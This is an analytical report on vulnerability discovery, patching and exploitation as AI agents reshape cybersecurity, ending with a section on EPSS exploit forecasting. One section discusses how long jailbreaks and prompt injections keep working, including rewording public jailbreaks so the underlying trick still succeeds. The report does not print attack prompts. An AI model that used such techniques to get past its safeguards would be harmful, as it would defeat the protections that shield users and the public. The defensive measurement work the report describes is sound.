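In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) questioned whether finding and patching flaws was worth the effort. Rescorla argued that if an honest researcher finds a bug and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect break-ins from it. The harm begins when attackers find the bug themselves or someone discloses it. Releasing a patch also discloses the bug, and attackers can then target anyone who hasn't installed it.

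Suppose attackers would do $1 million of damage if they discovered a secret flaw, while publishing a patch would lead to $100,000 of damage to users who are slow to install it. Even ignoring the cost of the search, finding and patching the flaw is worthwhile only if attackers had at least a 10% chance of discovering it on their own.

The chance of rediscovery used to be low. At RAND's 2017 estimate of 5.7% a year, it would take nearly two years to reach 10%. A vendor that kept a report secret for 90 days faced about a 1.4% risk that someone else would find the flaw in the meantime.

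Finding flaws could also be worthwhile if it left attackers with far fewer to find. If a program has 200 flaws, removing 100 makes an attacker's search much harder, but if it has 10,000, removing 100 makes little difference. The older evidence on whether flaws run low conflicts. Lbath and colleagues note that Rescorla found no clear depletion in mature software, whereas Ozment and Schechter found in 2006 that discoveries in the operating system OpenBSD had declined after years of audits. OpenBSD's developers take auditing unusually seriously, so this decline may not be typical.

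The 2026 records show no sign that the supply of undiscovered flaws is running out. According to Lbath and colleagues, the number of new CVE records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026, and was still rising in October. However, the same rise could occur in the early stages of a successful clear-out or if the supply were endless. Some maintainers expect the surge to end once agents have been through the existing code.

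### Rediscovery with shared tools

Rescorla's critics objected in 2004 that different people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed that this needed more study. AI makes the objection much stronger, because two people who use the same model on the same program are running nearly the same search, whereas two human experts differ in their training and habits.

Open-source maintainers began to notice more duplicate reports of flaws in 2026. Willy Tarreau, a developer on the Linux kernel's security list, said duplicates were arriving daily, "something that never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Another kernel maintainer, Greg KH (2026), wrote in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

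In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once. Bagnall doesn't give the period, but if it were 90 days, the annual rate would be about 80%, compared with RAND's 5.7%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because RAND studied flaws that their holders kept secret, probably including many difficult ones, while Samba's duplicates come from people all searching a popular program and reporting what they find. Even so, the gap is so large that RAND's figure is probably no longer a safe guide for flaws that AI can find.

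In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten cheaper models could find 95 published flaws that their company's AI system had already found in eight open-source projects. Each model searched four times, with and without an AI-written briefing on the code. The best, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the flaws, and the ten models together found 85. Twelve searches divided among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, or less than a dollar per flaw.

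The rate in practice should be lower, because Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine. AI had also already found every flaw in the test, and descriptions of some may have been in the models' training data. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells vulnerability-finding systems, and they warn readers to treat the benchmark as a vendor's.

The variation between flaws is probably a better guide than the average. With the briefing, all ten models found 21 of the flaws, and all ten missed 11 others. Of those 21, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, the languages of many web applications, while 9 of the 11 missed flaws were in C, which is common in older infrastructure software. Keeping an easily found flaw secret for 90 days seems fairly pointless, but a subtle flaw in C code may still stay hidden for a while.

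Another test suggests that the strongest models' discoveries are harder to repeat. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used six bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview and again gave the models the right file. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Six bugs is a very small sample, and much better models are now available.

The same model can also find different flaws from one run to the next. In *HoF-Bench*, 62% of the successes were flaws that a model found in some of its four attempts but not all. Models were more consistent on the small JavaScript programs in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), where 85% of the known flaws they found appeared in all five runs. An attacker can compensate for this inconsistency by paying for a few more runs or using several models.

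All these figures are for ordinary software. There is only anecdotal evidence about attacks on models themselves. For example, both GPT-Red and academic researchers found the fake chain-of-thought attack.

A high rate of rediscovery strengthens the case for finding flaws first. In the example above, a one-in-three chance that attackers find the flaw is well over the 10% needed to justify a patch. Rediscovery also helps estimate how many bugs there are to find. If two people each find 30 bugs and 10 are the same, the usual estimate of the total within their reach is 30 × 30/10 = 90. That is probably too low when both use the same tools, since they will tend to miss the same bugs. But heavy overlap still suggests that today's agents can find only a limited number of bugs, and a defender could fix them all. Each new generation of models will find more, so the defender will have to repeat the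 search.

Rediscovery weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, but coordinating the release of fixes is still worthwhile. Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack, so it matters more that everybody patches at once. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 took Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

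### How long a head start lasts

Defenders can use the strongest closed models to search for flaws before attackers can run an equally good model without safeguards. Several 2026 estimates put this lag at about four to eight months for hacking. AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months in October. Lyptus Research put it at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lbath and colleagues used twelve security benchmarks to estimate a lag of about 8 months, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0.

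The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the general gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. AISI also found a larger gap on long simulated attacks than on short tasks. But Lbath and colleagues describe a case at the short end of the range, GLM 5.3, which came out four months after selected partners got access to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview.

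How much a defender gains from a head start depends on how quickly it finds and fixes flaws. If finding and fixing a flaw takes a month on average, the flaw has about a 2% chance of surviving a four-month head start. If it takes a year on average, the chance is 72% after four months and 51% after eight.

Even a short head start changes the outcome of the investment game, which assumes that both sides begin searching at the same time. Suppose the defender in the example gets one month alone with the system, still with m = 1 and μ = 2. The flaw then has a 37% chance of surviving until the attacker can start. An attacker who knows this values the search 37% as much, which lowers vr/c from 4 to about 1.5. That is less than mμ, so the attacker doesn't search. If search is ten times cheaper, the attacker does search, but the chance of compromise is 23%, compared with 78% without the head start.

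A developer can give itself this sort of head start by testing before release. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests building AI discovery and repair into software development, so that many flaws never reach users. For code already in use, the advantage depends on who has access to the best models. Once a closed model is on general sale, attackers can use it too if they can get past its safeguards and avoid a ban. When a developer restricts a model to selected partners, those partners get a head start, but a small open-source project without access gets one only if somebody searches its code on its behalf and helps with repairs.

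## How long flaws last and how soon they are attacked

A head start helps defenders only if they can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. That depends on how long flaws go unfixed and how soon someone attacks them. Researchers measured both for ordinary software long before AI agents could find flaws. There is less evidence on jailbreaks, and most of it is indirect.

### Software before AI agents

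A flaw can last for years if its finder keeps it secret. RAND's 2017 study found that privately held zero-day exploits lasted about seven years on average before the underlying flaws became public. Flaws that attackers are using tend to become public sooner. A 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure.

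RAND measures from when the exploit's owner discovers the flaw, while Bilge and Dumitraş measure from the first attack. Every attack gives defenders a chance to notice, whereas an unused exploit leaves no evidence. Bilge and Dumitraş's figure of 312 days is probably an underestimate because it can't include attacks that nobody detected.

Flaws can also persist after disclosure. Lbath and colleagues cite research that found a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in companies. Silent updates reach half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for updates that users install themselves. In another study, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Hacktron's researchers got into OpenAI's forum through a flaw in a library, even though the library's developers had fixed it the year before.

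### What changed in 2026

The number of new CVE records, which catalog publicly disclosed flaws, more than doubled in 2026, and most of the growth came late in the year. Lbath and colleagues counted 4,302 new records in January and 16,949 in October. Only about 2.5% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most records list no tool, so the true share found by AI is unknown.

Many of the flaws are old. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the code, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month from July to October as in 2025. These old flaws make lifetime statistics easy to misread. Suppose people disclose 100 two-year-old flaws one year, then another 100 two-year-old flaws and 50 ten-year-old flaws the next. The average lifetime rises from 2 years to 4.7, even though the software has become cleaner.

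The time to fix a reported flaw has hardly changed. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to vendors, gives each vendor 120 days. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The medians are so close to the deadline that vendors are probably working to it. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, but it is based on six weeks of data and 28 fixes.

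Google's Chrome team has become slightly faster at fixing flaws. Its median repair time for outside reports was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025, and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Reports that credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have been better written or about simpler bugs, so the gap doesn't show that AI made the repairs faster.

The medians include only flaws that somebody fixed, so they can stay steady while a backlog of unfixed flaws grows. For example, a project might receive 100 reports one year and fix each in 100 days. If it receives 400 the next year, fixes 100 of them in 100 days each, and never gets to the rest, its median is still 100 days. Outside maintainers have left most bulk reports unfixed, so such a backlog could easily exist despite the steady medians. The Zero Day Initiative sample also contains no reports that credit an AI system.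 It is good evidence that established vendors still meet their deadlines, but weak evidence about everyone else.

### Two answers on time to exploit

Time to exploit is the delay between a flaw's disclosure or patch and the first known attack. It is negative if the attack comes first. Two prominent measurements of it seem to contradict each other.

Lbath and colleagues used CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay between record and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. In each of those years, 24% to 30% of the year's entries were on the list by the day their record appeared, with no trend in either figure.

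Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that the first observed attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019, and 5 days after it in 2023. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) estimates that in 2025 the first attack came an average of 7 days before the patch, and concludes that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, keeps a broader list of exploited flaws than CISA does. Its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from CVE record to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

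| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA lists the flaw | Listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days every year |
| Mandiant | Patch | First observed attack | Exploited flaws that Google's analysts tracked | Mean of 63 days, then 5, then −7 |
| Garrity | CVE record | First evidence of attack | All flaws newly added to VulnCheck's list | Median of 120 days, then 80 |

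Part of the disagreement comes from comparing a mean with a median. In a hypothetical set of ten flaws, attacks on two began 120 and 20 days before the patch, one began on the day of the patch, and the other seven began 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 16 and 32 days after it. The mean time from patch to attack is −7 days and the median is 3.5 days. Three of the attacks began on or before the day of the patch. The same set of flaws can therefore give both Mandiant's number and numbers like those of Lbath and colleagues.

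The mean also depends heavily on one attack. If the earliest attack had begun 60 days before its patch instead of 120, the mean would be −1 day and the median would still be 3.5. Only two of the ten attacks came before the patch, so we can't conclude from a mean of −7 that early attacks are routine. The attack came first in only 16% of the dated cases that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy compared.

The result also depends on when the count starts. Suppose a CVE record appears on 1 March, attackers strike on 4 March, CISA lists the flaw on 6 March, and the vendor releases a patch on 15 March. Mandiant counts from the patch to the attack, which gives −11 days. Lbath and colleagues count from the CVE record to the CISA listing, which gives 5 days, including the two days CISA took to list the flaw after the attack.

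### What each sample leaves out

The 90-day limit keeps the latest years from looking artificially fast, since attackers have had less time to exploit recent flaws. But it also guarantees a short median and can hide a speed-up. Suppose that each year attackers exploit 100 flaws in about 3 days and another 100 in about 200 days. Only the first group counts, so the median is about 3 days. If agents then let attackers exploit the second group in 60 days, all 200 flaws count and the median rises, even though no attack has become slower.

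Something like this may have begun. Garrity found that roughly 200 flaws were under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2025 (194) and 2024 (196), so the quickest attacks haven't become more common. If the median for the whole list still fell from 120 to 80 days, the change must have come mostly from flaws that attackers take longer to reach, and Lbath and colleagues leave out many of these.

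A rise in new flaws could also explain the shorter delays. The number of new CVE records grew by 45% in six months, so attackers had more new flaws to choose from. That would shorten the measured delays even if attackers behaved exactly as before. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10% over the same period.

Garrity's other measure is the share of flaws with evidence of attack on or before the day of the CVE record. It rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*), then fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026.

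Mandiant's sample has the opposite problem to the 90-day limit. Its report draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, which companies pay for when something has gone badly wrong. Kutscher discusses the mean of −7 days alongside espionage groups that use previously unknown flaws to attack routers and other network devices. If investigators saw more of these cases, the mean would fall even though ordinary companies faced the same delays as before.

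Time to exploit also leaves out later attacks, because it measures only when the first one happened. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server that at least two groups exploited before there was a patch and three more exploited afterwards. The flaw's time to exploit is negative because the first attack came before the patch, but a company that patched promptly could still have avoided attacks by the last three groups.

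Security vendors often report the speed and number of attacks together. Rapid7 (2026) announced in March that the number of exploited flaws of high or critical severity had risen by 105% as "attack timelines collapsed". That increase doesn't show that attackers exploit each flaw sooner. Rapid7 also has a commercial interest in reporting faster attacks, since it sells protection against them.

The big acceleration seems to have happened by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software. There is little sign of another up to mid-2026, apart from the fall in Garrity's median. Public exploit code took longer to appear in 2026, a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. Yet in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview has turned public patches into browser exploits within hours. Either attackers weren't using such models much or the catalogues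 missed that use, and Lbath and colleagues say they can't tell which from the records.

Faster patching doesn't help against attacks that begin before a patch exists, so the defender has to limit the damage and find the intruder. Kutscher reports that in 2025 intruders had been inside a network for a median of 14 days before discovery, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases and those involving North Korean IT workers, the median was 122 days. In the investment game's example, which used invented numbers, a defender facing an attacker with cheap, pay-as-you-go search had to lock intruders out within about 18 hours, far sooner than the 14-day median.

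### The rise in attacks since September

Lbath and colleagues wanted at least 104 days of follow-up for each flaw, so their attack data cover only CVE records published up to mid-July 2026. The data leave out, for example, a September attack on a flaw published in August, and any attack on a flaw among October's 16,949 new records. Two pieces of evidence from November suggest that things changed after mid-July.

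Britain's NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the agency blames "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through an attack. Developers built many of them for red teams. The most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly behind an October break-in at the European Commission, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers run the frameworks on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to closed ones.

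Only three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials were describing a surge in discovered flaws without a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks are new, and gives the examples of a forgotten access key and an unprotected interface. Mistakes like these are specific to one company and don't get CVE records, so agents could attack ten times as many of them without changing any measure of time to exploit.

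That would also fit the economics. An agent that checks a company for forgotten keys doesn't need to discover anything new, so it avoids most of the cost of validation. Lbath and colleagues cite a September report by Gambit Security on AI agents that broke into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target. At that price, attacking 400 retailers costs $10,000. The attacker profits if the campaign brings in more than that, even if most of the retailers have nothing worth stealing.

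The NCSC gives no count, which makes its "marked rise" hard to interpret. It also says the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. Defenders may therefore be noticing AI-driven attacks more often than quiet human ones and overestimating AI's share. If later frameworks are stealthier, defenders will underestimate it instead.

Japan's figures are more precise but give less evidence about the cause. The country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of personal data breaches a month from April to June and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) puts September's total at 303. The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October. These figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms.

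Some of the jump may come from a few large attacks. When attackers break into a cloud provider, every affected customer may have to file its own report. At September's rate, the regulator would have received about 160 reports in 16 days, around 670 fewer than it did. Seven attacks on providers, each affecting about 100 customers, would be enough to explain the difference. Companies also have to report a breach within three to five days of discovering it, so the October figures reflect when breaches were discovered, and some may have begun much earlier.

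Nippon.com says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's numbers don't show how many. Given those numbers and the NCSC's warning, the increase in attacks this autumn is probably real, and AI probably contributed to it. This evidence doesn't show that attackers are exploiting newly disclosed flaws any sooner.

### Attacks on AI software

Developers of AI systems inherit many old flaws from the ordinary packages they build on. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 open-source language-model projects and found 890 known flaws in the 482 Python packages they used. Half of these flaws went undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the first affected version was released, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

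Part of that difference may arise because people have had more time to find old flaws since the earlier study. The 56-month figure is also a poor measure of AI code itself, because the packages include basic tools for reading files and handling data that programmers use in all kinds of software. And the study could include only disclosed flaws; some of those still hidden will turn out to be older.

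Projects were slow to remove these flaws once they were public. Of the projects that listed their required packages, 75.8% included at least one version with a known flaw. Half of the package updates in the study came within 11 days of a clean version's release. But only 17.3% of the projects had merged any change related to a vulnerability, so the 11-day figure reflects a minority of projects. Some of the others are probably research code that nobody runs as a service, where an outdated package may do little harm.

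Attackers have started to target software built for AI. Garrity counts 28 exploited flaws in AI systems, including gateways, agents and tools for building models. If all 28 joined VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, they made up about 6% of its 495 new entries. VulnCheck saw attackers use ten of the 28 against its decoy machines.

Two of those ten were in Langflow, a program for building AI workflows. Attackers used them to get into the decoys, steal login details, install software that mines cryptocurrency, and try to reach other machines. Garrity thinks the login details were probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. Such stolen access could supply the illegal resellers that the NCSC mentions, so a badly patched AI program may help fund attacks on others.

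When Garrity wrote in July, neither of these Langflow flaws was on CISA's list. CISA had listed an earlier Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, on 5 May 2025, four weeks after its CVE record appeared. In September 2026, it added the flaw in the LiteLLM gateway described earlier. Counting the AI products on CISA's list would understate the problem, because CISA had listed only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers exploit on its decoys in the first half of 2026. Garrity's count is also biased, since a company will see more attacks on the kinds of software it chooses to run as decoys.

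AI products attract attackers for ordinary reasons. These products often hold access keys and company data, and many come from young open-source projects. A gateway that stores the keys to five model providers would be a good target even if the models behind it were perfectly secure.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Attackers who get into a company's systems can also misuse its AI tools. In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which said they had used one of its internal AI tools in the attack (The Korea Herald, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026).

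The theft took months to prepare. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), the preparation began in June, when an employee who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered program. The company replaced the computer and changed the login details. In September, a second engineer interviewed for a job that didn't exist, met the supposed chief executive online, and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the attacker used a compromised computer and the AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, the thieves took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets in four minutes.

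Neither account describes a flaw in the AI tool. Someone who controls an engineer's computer may be able to use the tool as the engineer would, and the tool can't easily distinguish between them. If that is what happened, there was nothing to patch and there will be no CVE record. Narrower permissions might have helped, such as requiring a second person's approval before the tool could access another developer's machine.

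The AI tool's contribution is unclear, since the attacker already had a foothold and might have reached the wallets without it. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, though North Korea denies involvement, and a group with months to work would probably have tried other routes. For Binance, the speed of patching mattered less than the nine days between the takeover of the developers' systems and the theft, when it had a chance to notice the intrusion.

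### How long jailbreaks and prompt injections keep working

Jailbreaks generally have no CVE record, so the CVE catalogue and CISA's list don't show when they were discovered, fixed or first used. Most of the useful evidence comes from tests of old attacks on newer models.

It is hard to define when a jailbreak has stopped working, because the same prompt may fail today and work tomorrow on the same model. When Gautam and colleagues retried prompts that had worked on GPT-5.4, only about 29% worked again. A researcher who retested each prompt once would have concluded that 71% had stopped working, though the developer had fixed nothing. If each prompt had a 29% chance of working per attempt, 82% would work at least once in five attempts. A better definition would be a large fall in the success rate over many attempts.

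A particular wording can also stop working long before the trick behind it does. Timm and colleagues reworded public jailbreaks, and the tricks behind them still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who can have an agent reword a prompt for a few cents cares mainly about how long the trick keeps working.

Early jailbreaks could last for months even without rewording. In 2023, Shen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. Five of them worked about 95% of the time on the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then in use. The oldest of the five had been public for more than 240 days, so the developer could have found it as easily as any attacker.

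More recent retests give mixed results. OpenAI cut the success rate of the fake chain-of-thought attack from over 95% to under 10% in less than a year. But a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on V4-Pro. How long an attack keeps working seems to depend mostly on how hard the developer tries to stop it.

Individual prompt injections can stop working while models remain vulnerable to new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 Gray Swan contest, but attackers given 15 attempts still succeeded 20% of the time with a newer set from early 2026. Tracking only the 2025 attacks would suggest that the problem had gone away, so a useful record would have to track both the old attacks and the effort needed to find a new one.

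Retesting an attack on new model versions shows only roughly when a flaw was fixed. If an attack works on a model released in January and fails on its successor released in July, the developer may have fixed the flaw at any time in between, perhaps with a filter that took effect in February. The attack may also still work on the January model, because developers often keep selling older models after releasing new ones. A business that built its product on that model and never switched would then remain as exposed as before. In open-weight models, a flaw may remain exploitable indefinitely.

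Measuring jailbreak lifetimes properly would be cheap. A tester could try each of 200 known attacks 20 times a month on every major model and publish the success rates. At 2 cents per attempt, this would cost $80 per model per month, plus the cost of grading 4,000 answers. The tester would have to keep some of the attacks private, because developers could otherwise block the exact wording and appear to have fixed the weakness. Adding a few new rewordings each month would show whether a developer had fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the known wording.

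## Predicting which AI flaws will be exploited

Most organisations can't fix every flaw in the software they run, so they have to guess which ones attackers will use. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky et al., 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies in which the typical company fixed about 15% of its open flaws in a month. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) provides a free daily forecast for flaws with CVE records, including those in AI software. Jailbreaks and most prompt injections have no such forecast, and it would be hard to build one.

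### How EPSS works

EPSS estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. Counting all attempts makes them fairly easy to record, but a high score therefore predicts attempts rather than successful break-ins.

The forecasts start from records of real attacks. For version 3, which Jacobs and colleagues describe, four organisations supplied data from intrusion detectors and decoy machines around the world. The researchers noted whether any of these sensors had recorded an attempt to exploit each flaw on each day. From July 2016 to December 2022, they collected 6.4 million such observations, covering 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all published flaws.

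The researchers then trained a model to distinguish the attacked flaws from the rest. Version 3 has 1,477 inputs, including the vendor, the flaw's age, key phrases from its description, mentions on Twitter, and whether common hacking tools can scan for it. The most informative group of inputs covered public exploit code, meaning programs that carry out the attack. The model combines many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Every day the system updates the inputs and publishes a new score for each CVE, so a score can jump soon after someone posts exploit code.

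The most widely used severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score reflects how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much an attack could damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is, so it doesn't rise when attacks begin.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS leaves out the damage an attack would do. A defender needs to know both the likelihood of an attack and the damage. A flaw with a 2% chance of causing a $5 million loss has an expected cost of $100,000, while one with a 50% chance of causing a $20,000 loss has an expected cost of $10,000.

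Because the scores are probabilities, defenders can also combine them. If a server has ten flaws that each score 5%, and the attacks are independent, the chance that someone tries to exploit at least one of them within 30 days is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

### Coverage and efficiency

Coverage and efficiency measure how well a method chooses flaws to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the method prioritises, and efficiency is the share of prioritised flaws that attackers exploit.

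Suppose a company has 10,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 300 of them. With invented but fairly typical numbers, four ways of choosing might compare like this:

| Policy | Flaws fixed | Exploited flaws caught | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 600 | 18 | 6% | 3% |
| Fix everything with a severity of 7 or more | 5,000 | 225 | 75% | 4.5% |
| Fix everything above a low predicted probability | 600 | 225 | 75% | 37.5% |
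| Fix everything above a high predicted probability | 200 | 130 | 43% | 65% |

The severity policy takes more than eight times as much work as the low-threshold policy to catch the same number of exploited flaws. Raising the threshold makes each repair more likely to fix a flaw that will be exploited, but it also leaves more exploited flaws open. A company with a small team may have to accept that, while a bank would probably pay to fix more of them.

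### How well the forecasts have done

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, which predicted whether sensors would record attacks on a flaw within 12 months of its publication. Sensors recorded such attacks on 921 (3.7%) of the 25,159 flaws in the study, which were published over two years. The model was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It used 16 variables in a logistic regression, a formula in which each variable multiplies the odds by a fixed amount.

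Published demonstration code multiplied the odds of an attack by about 4.5. A flaw with a 10% chance of attack without such code would have a 33% chance with it. Attackers exploited 37.1% of the flaws that a ready-made hacking tool could attack.

Cyentia Institute's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*, a summary of the study, reports that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more required 2,773 repairs. The new model achieved the same coverage with 1,091 repairs, or 60.7% fewer.

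Later versions did better. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares version 4 with the same CVSS policy. Under that policy, a defender had to fix 50.7% of flaws to cover about three quarters of those under attack. With EPSS, a defender could get roughly the same coverage by fixing 6%, and efficiency rose from about 6% to 47%. Empirical Security helps build and maintain EPSS and sells related services.

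EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 on a measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. The stated 23% improvement is the relative increase in this score, not in the number of exploited flaws defenders will catch, which depends on where they set the threshold.

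An independent test of version 4 gave less favorable results. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ranked flaws by their scores 30 days after publication and selected the top 5%. They then counted how many of those CISA added to its known-exploited list in the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later listed by CISA | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
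| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A random 5% would have caught about two of the 40 flaws and fewer than one of the 11, so EPSS clearly has some predictive power. The second group is too small to show which score is better. So many flaws share a CVSS score of 9.8 that most places on the CVSS list depended on the order in which the flaws appeared. With a different tie-breaking rule, CVSS could have caught anywhere from one to five of the 11, but no rule would have raised its total above nine of the 40.

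This test is harder than those by EPSS's makers because it excludes flaws that CISA had already listed by day 30, and because CISA lists far fewer flaws than the sensors record attacks on. Only 0.83% of the flaws that EPSS selected in 2025 later joined CISA's list, but a perfect selection of that size would have reached only 2.1%. More worryingly, EPSS missed 24 of the 40 flaws that later joined the list.

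### Anthropic's recommendation

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (April 2026) advises security teams to patch everything on CISA's known-exploited list immediately. For the rest, it recommends using EPSS and fixing every flaw that scores above a threshold the team chooses. It also advises teams to plan for about ten times as many findings.

That order makes sense. When Jacobs and colleagues tested CISA's list in December 2022, its efficiency was 53.2% but its coverage was only 5.9%. A company that fixed only the flaws on the list would have used its time well but left most of the attacked flaws open.

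Practitioners already knew this advice. Roytman notes in *Predict, Don't Enumerate* that more than 120 vendors already build EPSS into their products. Roytman, who co-wrote the 2019 study, thinks the endorsement will mainly help security managers persuade auditors, who still tend to ask for severity scores.

### What the scores miss

Critics say that EPSS reacts to attacks more than it predicts them. *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* (Netzer, 2026) examines 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026. The median change in score was 121 times larger after listing than before, and all 22 scores rose on the second day after listing.

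The figure of 121 is weaker evidence against EPSS than it seems. Version 3 used CISA's list as an input, so scores should jump after a listing if EPSS still uses it. Netzer also works for a company that sells a competing rating. A fairer test is how highly EPSS ranked these flaws before CISA listed them, and Martinuz and Ceravolo's work suggests a coverage of about 40%. In one of their cases, a flaw's score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% at 30 days, more than seven weeks before CISA listed it.

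Some attacks come too early for any forecast of this kind. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) found that about 17% of the 245 flaws CISA added to its known-exploited list in 2025 had no EPSS score when defenders needed to decide. Patching the flaws on that list first, as Anthropic advises, partly addresses this gap.

A deeper problem is that the model learns from past attacks. In the 2019 study, attackers exploited 21.2% of Microsoft's flaws, compared with 3.7% of flaws overall, presumably because so many people use Microsoft's products. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers concentrated on popular software because writing an exploit had a high fixed cost. If agents remove most of that cost, small and obscure programs become worth attacking, and a model trained on older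 attacks will underestimate their risk.

EPSS's makers have so far retrained it every year or two. Before the recent surge in AI-assisted attacks, that was frequent enough. Empirical Security found that version 3 became only slightly less accurate over two years. Attackers' habits may now change too fast for that schedule.

Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that most of their detectors recognise only attacks that match an existing signature, and that the detectors mainly monitor machines facing the public internet. If attackers exploit an AI agent inside a company's network and no sensor detects it, the training data will record that flaw as unexploited. Version 4 added evidence from malware and from software on individual computers, which should help with some of these cases.

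EPSS also can't score a flaw without a CVE record. The first version could in principle have done so, because anyone could enter a flaw's features in the spreadsheet. Version 2 dropped this option in exchange for more data and better accuracy. The change was worthwhile for ordinary software, but it excludes nearly all jailbreaks.

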